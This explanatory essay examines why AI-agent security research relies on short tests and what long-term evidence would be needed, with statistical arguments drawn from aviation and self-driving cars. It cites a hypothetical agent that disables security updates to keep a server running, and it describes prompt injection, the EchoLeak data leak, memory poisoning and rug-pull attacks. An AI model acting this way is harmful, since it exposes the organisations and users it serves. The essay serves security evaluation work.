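# The lack of long-term studies of AI agents and what it means for security evidence

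## What long-term evidence about AI agents is

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. Besides producing text, as a chatbot does, it can run code, send messages, change files or place orders. Organisations now use agents for months at a stretch, but most of what researchers know about agent security comes from tests that end within minutes or hours. Long-term evidence comes from longitudinal studies, in which researchers repeatedly observe the same agents, or comparable samples, over a calendar period long enough to show whether the agents stay secure.

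For example, an office might want an agent to handle its email. The developer tests the agent for one hour on a backlog that a skilled assistant would need five hours to sort and answer, and nothing goes wrong. The office then uses the agent for a year. The office can learn something from the test about how the agent will behave over that year, but much less than the lack of problems suggests.

### The parts of an agent, and how they fail

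In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) combined with external tools, external data sources, memory, planning workflows and the privileges it needs to act. In the email agent, the model reads messages and decides what to do. Software around the model assembles the text the model receives at each step and carries out its decisions. Tools search the mailbox, open the calendar and send replies. Memory stores notes on contacts and preferences from one session to the next. Permissions determine which mailboxes the agent can open and whether it can send replies without a person's approval. A deployment is one agent as an organisation runs it, including the people who supervise it.

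*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack can move through these parts in a loop. A hostile input alters the model's reasoning, the resulting decision changes memory or triggers a tool, the tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads that change as new information.

The best-known failure is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Anyone who can write to the office can attempt this. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a weakness that became known in mid-2025 and allowed crafted emails to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Memory poisoning puts false or hostile content into what the agent stores, where it can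 affect decisions long after the message that carried it.

An agent can also hold more permissions than its job requires. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner checked its permissions only when first deploying it. In that scenario, an attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access, and the attack is discovered late because the logs record the actions under a trusted identity. A plug-in or outside service may also be hostile from the start, or may turn hostile after behaving well long enough to be trusted, which security researchers call a rug pull.

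Some harm occurs without an attacker. In another example from the guidance, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Chhabra and colleagues add that badly worded requests, or the gradual build-up of context in a long conversation, can move an agent away from its instructions. Such unintended change over a long run or deployment is known as drift.

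Prompt injection can happen in the first minute of use, so an hour-long test has a fair chance of catching it. Other problems take time to develop, such as a rug pull, permissions that nobody has reviewed for months, or a memory full of half-true notes. A tester who starts with a new agent, an empty memory and a fresh list of permissions removes the conditions for these failures.

### Four measures of time

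Writing about agents often conflates four different durations. One is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task. The best-known statistic in the field is based on it. This is the 50% time horizon of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and it is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* answers "No" in its FAQ to the question of whether this is how long agents can act autonomously. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that the horizon represents the amount of human labour a model can replace at that success rate, and that models usually work much faster than people. The same note gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes (95% confidence interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours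 25 minutes), which is about the size of the office's five-hour backlog.

Run time is the time from when an agent starts until it stops, including any waiting. It doesn't always track task length. An agent that waits three days for a supplier's answer has a long run time but very little to do. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) seldom include such waiting. According to *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor something over time, earlier benchmarks for long tasks and for web use generally run each task to completion in one unbroken loop, with little or no waiting.

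The observation window is the calendar period over which a study observes its subjects, and exposure is the amount of agent activity it observes. If the developer ran a thousand copies of the hour-long test in one afternoon, the study would gain much more exposure, but its window would still be an afternoon. Nobody outside the office would have had time to learn that it uses an agent and write messages for it. The supplier would not have replaced the model, and the staff would not have got used to clicking "approve".

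The age of a deployment is how long the agent has been in service when it is measured. If a researcher spends one day studying an agent that has been in service for eleven months, the window is one day and the age is eleven months. The study can reveal what the agent has accumulated, but not when or how. Even one-day studies of long-running agents are rare in testing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a paper on the ageing of deployed agents, notes that benchmarks for agent memory mostly measure capability at a single point in time, and that the benchmarks it lists assume the memory design stays the same throughout the run.

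| Measure | In the developer's test | In the office's year |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Five hours of human work | Different for every batch of mail |
| Run time | One hour | Perhaps a few minutes whenever mail arrives |
| Observation window | One hour | A year if somebody keeps and studies the records, otherwise nothing |
| Age of the deployment | Zero | Rises from zero to one year |

The phrase "long-horizon" causes much of the confusion. In most papers on agents it refers to a task with many steps, so a long-horizon test may last only a few hours. *Agents in the Large* (2026) distinguishes how long an agent can keep executing a task from how well it can sustain a service while goals change and context accumulates. It adds that realistic benchmarks for sustained service remain underdeveloped.

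### What security evidence is evidence for

An office that asks whether its email agent is secure may want to know whether a weakness exists, how often it causes harm, whether some control reduces the harm, or whether the answers will still be true later.

The easiest thing to establish is that a weakness exists. If a tester plants a message with hidden instructions and the agent forwards a confidential file, the weakness is real, at least for that version in that configuration, and longer observation isn't needed to confirm it. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have tried the wrong messages. Even a positive result needs a careful description. Baek and colleagues separate three outcomes that the literature tends to lump together as "attack success": the model's reply changes, the agent chooses a different action, or something unauthorised verifiably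 happens in the world. The office would lose its confidential file only in the third case.

A test can't measure how often a weakness causes harm in actual use. Suppose 3 of a tester's 10 planted messages succeed against an office's AI agent. The 30% attack success rate is useful for comparing that agent with another, but the office's actual losses also depend on how many hostile messages arrive in a month, how closely they resemble the tester's, and how many of the agent's mistakes a colleague notices in time. The test measures none of these, so an incident rate, which is incidents divided by exposure, has to come from agents in use.

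A short experiment can test a control such as an incoming mail filter reasonably well. The tester sends the same messages with the filter on and with it off, then compares the results, which apply only to those messages. Baek and colleagues ask evaluators to distinguish protection against a tested attack from any broader claim of security, and to measure how much the control disrupts ordinary work. That disruption also matters in the long term, because an office may well turn off a filter that keeps blocking invoices.

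Short tests are weakest at showing whether effects last, but they can provide some evidence. AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks on agents over extended interactions, plants malicious memories in one phase and checks in a later scenario whether the agent retrieves and acts on them. A positive result shows, without months of testing, that a compromise can last beyond the session in which it began. The design does not test whether the planted memory would remain effective after a year in which the agent rewrites its notes, the supplier updates the model and thousands of legitimate messages arrive.

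Showing that a problem has gone is even harder. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a review of agents that update their own memory, skills or workflows from experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, while a claim of recovery has to cover the places where the same influence could become active again. They argue that scores for immediate blocking can't be used to distinguish stopping an event from repairing its cause. In the office, the filter may stop the agent from forwarding the file today but leave the false note that made forwarding seem right in the agent's memory.

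### Reviews that report the gap

Several reviews of the literature conclude that research leans towards short tests. They differ a good deal in how much weight they can bear.

The most useful review is by Baek and colleagues, who covered 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026 and looked closely at 22 that carried out real attacks, along with 11 benchmarks. They found that the evidence concentrated on attacks with relatively immediate effects, with less on compromise that carries over from one session to another. Only 7 of the 22 studies tested a defence in any concrete way. The reviewers state that these findings describe the studies they selected and do not prove that such work is missing elsewhere. This caution is justified because they included only studies that had released code, data or similar material. A company that had monitored its own email agents for a year could hardly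 publish the mailboxes, so the rule may have excluded some long-term studies. Their table of the 22 studies also has no column for duration, so readers can't use it to check how long each study lasted. The reviewers' description of the evidence as "short-horizon" is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one.

Chen and colleagues worked from a much larger pool of 683 papers. They report that research has concentrated on how harmful influence gets into an agent's stored state, becomes active and can be contained immediately, while there is little evidence on full repair or on what happens once the agent resumes learning. They call for longitudinal evidence in place of one-time measurement. But by "longitudinal" they mean evaluation across a sequence of changes to the agent's state, which a laboratory might complete in a day, so they are only indirectly calling for studies that run for longer.

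A third review, *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (Almalki and Masud, 2026), states most directly that existing evaluations often suit single-step systems and miss the persistence and long-term effects of attacks. However, it adds very little evidence for this claim. It covers twenty papers selected for relevance, describes no systematic search, and includes some papers that are not about agents, such as a benchmark of medical language models. It also rates whole groups of earlier studies as "limited" or "partial" on long-horizon analysis and itself as "comprehensive", without giving a rule for the ratings.

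In *Emergence of Agentic AI*, Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) reviewed agentic AI in general, with security as one topic among many. They screened 4,130 database records, kept 72 articles, and added 22 by following references. The search stopped at 2025. They call field studies and longitudinal evaluations essential for validating how agents perform in real settings over the long term. They also observed that the applications in the literature they reviewed were either theoretical or not yet in large-scale use. If so, there was little long-term use to study. Some of the study designs they propose are cross-sectional, meaning they measure at only one point in time, but they also ask for protocols that track drift.

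Similar complaints appear elsewhere. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) had already called for a shift from "single-shot" scoring to a longitudinal view, and Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, list the lack of long-horizon evaluation among the field's main challenges. These reviews draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, provides somewhat more independent support. It reviewed publications but also held three workshops in 2025, and it reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, though for deployed AI of every kind, not only agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, writing specifically about agents, warn that many current evaluation methods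 only partly capture real deployment conditions.

Not every review lists the lack of long-term studies as a gap. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers 85 papers under PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and names three gaps in earlier surveys: their treatment of agent architectures, their attention to detection and mitigation compared with weaknesses, and their formal rigour. Because these gaps are in surveys rather than experiments, the omission is weak evidence that the experiments last long enough.

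The disagreement over the remedy is more substantial. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that exhaustive long-horizon evaluation is intractable because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, an agent has a hundred possible two-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. The survey instead recommends stress-testing hand-picked dangerous sequences, measuring the time until an agent first breaks a rule, and building sets of repeat tests from past incidents. Testing everything the email agent might do is indeed impossible, but a longitudinal study has the more modest aim of recording what the agent does during its year in the office, with whatever mail arrives. The survey's substitutes also depend partly on such observation, since someone must observe an incident before anyone can build a test from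 it.

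## Why most studies of agents are short

Most agents are too new to have been studied for long. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Developers had released 24 of them, or given them major new agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. A researcher who began studying one of these 24 when it was released or updated would have had at most two years of records by the end of 2025, and often much less. This obstacle will disappear as agents get older. Some other obstacles will last as long as models keep changing quickly and companies keep their records private.

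### Deployed agents have mostly done short work

Developers also had little reason to test long runs, because the agents in use seldom worked for long without a person intervening. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use. They asked how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, where a step is roughly one decision and the action that follows. Of the 60 respondents who answered for a deployed system, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five.

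The interviews suggest that teams chose to limit their agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, engineers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one team let its agent explore freely, inside an isolated test environment. Teams accepted less capable agents so that they could control them. If a person checks the work after every fourth step, an error has little chance to compound within a run, so a week-long test of such an agent would look like a waste of money.

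The researchers recruited their sample largely through their own professional networks, and they present their findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A bigger limitation here is that the number of steps an agent takes before someone intervenes measures the length of a run, not of a deployment. An email agent that drafts a reply in four steps and waits for approval can do that every working day for a year, with its memory growing throughout. Some of the surveyed systems served more than a million users a day. Short runs therefore explain why there is little evidence about long runs, but not why nobody has published a year's record of short ones.

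Newer evidence on how long agents work is mixed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at about 45 seconds, although the longest stretches grew considerably over the months it covers. The Index lists six business platforms whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and can finish without human involvement. This is what the platforms allow, and it is little evidence of how customers use them. Still, an office could already have set up its email agent this way at the end of 2025, so the fact that agents work in short stretches is becoming a weaker reason to keep studies short.

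### The model changes before a long study ends

The pace of new releases is a more lasting problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about seven times during a year-long study.

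Suppose a researcher had begun a year-long study of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the day the model was released. According to Epoch AI's table of models, Anthropic released four successors before the study would have ended: Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May, six days after the end of the study. It came 42 days after Opus 4.7, the shortest of the five gaps between releases, so releases in this line at least show no sign of slowing down.

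Organisations don't have to switch when a new model is released, and some deliberately keep the old one. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break an agent's workflow, because engineers have fitted the prompts and surrounding software to the old model's behaviour. They also found that some teams run old models alongside new ones for this reason. The email agent in a particular office may therefore change less often than the top of Epoch's index. Turnover among the top models reduces interest in a study's findings more than it disrupts the study itself. By the end of a year-long study, most readers will want to know about a model that it didn't cover.

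Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can repeat the first measurement. When METR, which developed the time horizon measure, introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This was partly because some models were no longer publicly available, and partly because some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software through which a model calls tools. METR needed only to run new tests on old models. Returning to an old deployment with its tools, memory and users intact is much harder.

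The rest of a deployment changes too. The office connects the agent to its calendar, rewrites the prompt after a complaint, or lets the agent send routine replies without approval. Anthropic found that users let Claude Code act without manual approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions when new to more than 40% by their 750th session. If security incidents decline in the sixth month, after a model update, a new mail filter and a staff briefing, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which of the three helped. Some study designs cope with these changes better than others.

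### Long tests cost a lot, and models outgrow them

Laboratory tests avoid some of these difficulties, but even the best-known suite has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite, only 5 would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR regards measurements beyond that length as unreliable. For most of the long tasks, the human completion times are estimated rather than measured, because timing one attempt at a 16-hour task would mean paying a specialist for two full working days, and one attempt is weak evidence of how long other specialists would need.

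The shortage of long tasks makes the results sensitive to statistical assumptions. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates task length to the model's success rate, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to locate that point, so the estimate depends more on the assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its task suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. In mid-August, METR's public tracker still listed the same suite as current, with a warning that METR may skip some models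 entirely because of limited capacity.

MirrorCode, a newer benchmark that Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, runs for much longer. In it, an AI must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the AI may write code on its own for weeks at a time, and the best model had scored 56% by early July. MirrorCode shows that researchers can keep an agent working for weeks, but it measures capability. A comparable security test would also need people who send the agent messages, attackers who learn from failed attempts, and software updates that arrive during the test.

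Security benchmarks barely cover these conditions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to unfold. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests threats that build up across sessions. Chu coded the papers alone. The survey also leaves out vendor reports and most conference talks by practitioners, so the finding applies to the academic literature. The finding seems slightly too strong, since AgentLAB's planted memories come close to such a test. Research on attacks has moved faster than research on benchmarks. The number of papers in Chu's corpus on memory attacks across sessions rose from three to six when Chu extended the search to April 2026.

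Even a basic test set for an agent in real use can take months to build. Pan and colleagues describe teams in regulated fields that spent months collecting and labelling examples because no public data existed. Feedback can be just as slow. One team, whose agent handled insurance work, learned of the agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays in patient approvals. Fifteen of the 20 teams in the study used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

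More money, better tooling and cheaper models can reduce these costs, but two limits would remain. The maximum difficulty of the tasks has to keep rising as models get stronger. Longer tasks also don't by themselves lengthen the period of observation, since researchers can run a hundred of them in parallel over a weekend.

### Each party sees only part of a deployment

A researcher who wants to follow the office's email agent for a year, and accepts that it will change in that time, may find that nobody holds the complete record.

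The company that provides the model receives every request an agent sends to it, but Anthropic says it can't reliably tell which requests from customers' own software belong to the same agent session. For those customers, it therefore examined tool calls individually and couldn't reconstruct longer sequences. It also couldn't tell whether an agent had really executed a financial trade or was taking part in a test, or whether a person had reviewed the result afterwards. This seriously limits security research especially, because a poisoned memory might show up as a link between a message in March and a payment in June, each of which looks harmless on its own.

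Anthropic can link the requests made through its own product, Claude Code. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, which shows that a provider can monitor use for months. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so even this study lacks a long record of each user.

A platform company often stands between the provider and the customer. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot Breeze, where businesses build their own agents from templates. The platform can't foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, the customer can't inspect the underlying model, and neither fully sees what the other contributes. The office knows what happened to its mail, but it may have no usable log of the agent's actions. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when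 they reach a usage limit.

Engineers could solve much of this by giving each deployment a lasting identifier and keeping a common log. Privacy would then become a greater obstacle. Anthropic already bars its researchers from manually reading the data behind its usage study. A year of linked requests would reveal far more than a single request about the office and everyone who writes to it. Customers have good reason to object to such a record, and the people who email them have had no chance to consent to it.

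Researchers outside the companies see even less. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations, errors in the categories were hard to catch.

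The pilot is a real advance, and the contracts left the groups free to publish results that Anthropic might dislike. But it has clear limits as a model for long-term security research. It covered two months, and none of the three groups studied security. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This was a sensible precaution and affected less than 5% of the categories in each study, but those categories are among the ones a security researcher would most want to see. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive, and has not decided how far it can expand it.

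### Companies gain little by publishing

Developers could make up for some of this by publishing their own results, but so far most publish very little. The Index has eight fields on safety and evaluation for each agent, 240 in all, and its reviewers found no public information for 135 of them. For 25 of the 30 agents, there are no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there is no public information about third-party testing. Only four have a system card (a developer's published account of a system's safety and testing) that covers the agent itself and not just its underlying model. The gaps are widest for enterprise agents, the category an office would probably choose from to automate its mailbox. Their fields are 66% empty, compared with 44% for chat agents.

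An empty field means that the reviewers found nothing public, but the company may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal work. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the project's first edition, had already found that developers shared plenty of information about capabilities but little about safety. The two editions chose their agents by different rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

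Secrecy also hinders studies that need companies' cooperation. Pan and colleagues anonymised every case in their study, and report that production agents are typically proprietary, which limited participation. Companies are likely to be more reluctant to join a security study, since a detailed record of incidents may help attackers, worry customers and lead to lawsuits.

If a company publishes how many agent-months lie behind its incidents, outsiders can calculate an incident rate and criticise it, which they can't do to a competitor that publishes neither number. Developers generally have no duty to publish these exposure figures, so silence is often the safest commercial choice. A company that has had a good year may still be glad to publish. If only such companies do, the published long-term records will make agents look safer than they are. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary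 reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

Academic researchers have their own reasons to keep studies short. One is that newer models may come out before a study is published. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 as the models behind their agents. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the month the fieldwork ended and before the paper appeared. This risk is greater for a researcher who spends a year on one deployment, and colleagues can publish several short tests of newer models in the same time. Funders and journals could encourage long studies by committing to them before the results are known. Companies are harder to persuade, because running an agent for longer gives them a longer record but no new reason to share it.

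## How much observation a security claim needs

Suppose a company publishes a year of records from its email agents, and the records contain no security incidents. How strongly the records support a claim that the agents are secure depends first on how many agents and months they cover, and for rare incidents that number must be very large.

### The rule of three

One agent in service for one month makes one agent-month. Treat each agent-month as a trial, and let p be the chance of a serious incident in it. If the trials are independent and p is the same in all of them, the chance of getting through n agent-months without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

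(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After zero incidents in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

To claim fewer than one serious incident per 10,000 agent-months, the company therefore needs about 30,000 agent-months without one. It could watch 2,500 agents for a year, or 1,000 agents for two and a half years. One incident raises the requirement to about 47,000 agent-months, and a second raises it to about 63,000.

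An office with one email agent has much less evidence. A year without an incident gives it 12 agent-months, which can't rule out an incident every four or five months. The developer's tests help less than the office might expect from how many there are. If the developer runs the one-hour test a thousand times, with a different backlog each time, and each backlog amounts to one working day of mail, the tests cover about 48 agent-months of work. Even if nothing goes wrong in any test and the test mail is exactly as hostile as real mail, the results can't rule out one incident every 16 agent-months.

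The 95% confidence level means that an agent whose true rate is exactly at the bound would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the agent is safe. If twenty companies ran such agents, on average one would get a clean record by luck, and that company would have the best reason to publish.

### What aircraft and cars taught engineers

The same arithmetic applies to flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit runs for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years.

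Butler and Finelli called a system "ultrareliable", their most demanding category, if it failed less than once in ten million hours. Nobody asks this of an email agent, but the company's claim falls just short of it. For an agent in service around the clock, one incident per 10,000 agent-months is one per 7.3 million hours.

Butler and Finelli did find one favourable case. Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs in service and testers can feed it inputs much faster. With one input a month in service and a tenth of a second per test, testers could expect to see a failure of a one-in-a-billion system within 16 days. An email agent is a little like this, since a developer can replay a month of mail in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than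 producing it. For the email agent, someone would have to check thousands of replies, and the replayed mail wouldn't include attacks that haven't been written yet.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior beliefs with test results. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so the office's clean year justifies only even odds on a second clean year.

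An observer who wants to claim more needs other evidence. A developer's good track record helps, but only slowly. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini found that even a good track record combined with a long test without failures didn't bring a dramatic improvement. Fixing each fault as it appears also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

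Arguments from design can sometimes support a security claim better than observation can. An agent that has no tool for sending mail can't email a confidential file to an attacker, and the office can believe this without 30,000 agent-months of observation, provided the description of the agent's tools is accurate and complete. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product itself. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) noted that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

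In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and judged that its basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now uncertain whether the simulation, and the method of judging its results, could be trusted. They also objected to readers' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Testing may well support a stronger claim about an agent with two tools and a narrow job than about one with free access to a company's network.

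Self-driving cars offer a more recent and more encouraging comparison. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Since real cars will have some fatal crashes, the paper also works out harder cases. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. Comparisons between security controls for agents run into the same problem.

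Ten years later, part of this evidence exists. According to the robotaxi company Waymo (2026), its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Even a perfect record over those miles would not have met Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths, which requires 275 million. More common crashes can be measured over fewer miles. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 94%. This implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50.

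A record of no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety when few were expected. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries. Waymo calculates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none. The company's evidence for Atlanta comes from more frequent kinds of crash, for which it reports statistically significant differences.

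Waymo analyzed its own data, and Quartz (2026) reports that the figures cover only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Still, they show that counting crashes over a long period can settle a question that test drives couldn't. It helped that cars record their mileage, crashes are hard to overlook, and human drivers provide a benchmark. AI agents have no equivalent record of operating time, and the theft of a file can easily go unnoticed.

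### How a thousand agents can count as twenty

A company in a hurry might watch 30,000 agents for one month instead of 1,000 agents for thirty months. Both give 30,000 agent-months of observation, but they are equally good evidence only if the agents fail independently and the incident rate stays constant, as the rule of three assumes.

Agents are unlikely to fail independently. Thousands of them may run on the same model, use the same plug-in and receive the same hostile message. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this kind of similarity with the design effect. For a group of m subjects in which any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

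1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of subjects by the design effect gives the number of independent subjects that would be equally informative. With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so the 1,000 agents are about as informative as 20 independent ones.

Even a small correlation between agents' incidents limits how much a study gains from adding agents. With a correlation of 0.05 and rare incidents, if one agent has an incident in a given month, any other agent has roughly a 5% chance of having one too. The effective number of agents can never rise above 1/ρ, which here is 20. By the rule of three, 20 agents observed for a month give an upper bound of 15% a month, whereas 1,000 independent agents would give 0.3%. The 15% is only rough, because the design effect describes the spread of an average and the exact bound depends on how the failures cluster.

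The value of 0.05 is also an illustration, not a measurement, but older experiments with ordinary software suggest that failures cluster. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make others fail. Copies of one agent have much more in common than 27 versions of a program, so they probably fail together even more often.

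The source of the correlation matters a good deal. If 100 offices have ten agents each, and only agents in the same office tend to fail together, the design effect is 1.45 and the 1,000 agents count as about 690 independent ones. Recruiting many offices with different suppliers can therefore help a study a lot, but it doesn't help if all the offices depend on the same model and the weakness is in that model.

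A longer study provides more evidence about shared causes of failure, which adding agents can't do. Suppose there is a small chance each month that the supplier releases a faulty update that exposes every agent at once. A study of 30,000 agents over one month gives that event one chance to happen, while a study of 1,000 agents over thirty months gives it thirty. But thirty months without such an event only put an upper bound of about 10% on its monthly probability, so neither study comes close to supporting a claim of one in 10,000 if a shared failure is possible.

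### Why the rate changes under attack

Security incidents differ from ordinary software faults because attackers study the system, so the chance of an incident next month depends on what they have learned by then. A message that works against one office's agent can be in every other office's inbox a week later.

After a conventional software product is released, it often takes a while before anyone finds the first vulnerability, a pattern known as the honeymoon effect. Clark, Blaze and Smith note in *Blood in the Water* that attackers take considerably longer to find the first exploitable flaws than later ones, although the first are presumably the easiest to find. If flaws came to light in order of difficulty, as they do in Littlewood and Strigini's account of debugging, the intervals between discoveries should grow longer instead.

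The main reason seems to be how well attackers know the software. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed source software. They found that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than properties of the software itself, such as code quality. A clean record from the first months, including one from a one-month study, may therefore show only that attackers don't yet know the product well.

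It isn't clear how strongly the effect applies to agents. Anyone who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection, so attackers may need less time to learn an agent than to learn compiled code. Techniques that worked on the last model may also work on the next. But attackers have little reason to study one office's purchasing agent until it controls enough money to be worth attacking, which may take a year.

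The rate can also fall. Ozment and Schechter's 2006 study followed successive versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers particularly emphasize security, over several years. They found that people reported vulnerabilities in its oldest code less often over time, though the decline was slow. This doesn't contradict the honeymoon effect, which concerns the period soon after a release. But the improvement depended on old code staying in place for years while developers repaired it. When an office replaces the model behind its agent, it keeps much less of the system that has been tested in use.

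Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in a system's life, which takes more testing than estimating one constant rate. Replacing the model causes a similar problem because a clean record, strictly speaking, applies only to the version that produced it. If a company runs 1,000 agents and changes the model every three months, each version collects only 3,000 agent-months, enough to claim fewer than one incident per 1,000 agent-months. The company can pool the versions to get more agent-months, but then it has to argue that the new model is no easier to attack than the old one. Short tests on both models can support that argument better than they can establish the rate itself.

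### Incidents that come to light too late

A month with no known incident may still have had one, although it has been counted as incident-free so far. Data theft may go unnoticed for months, especially when the agent's logs show a trusted account doing something it is allowed to do. This delay in detection alone makes shorter studies miss more incidents.

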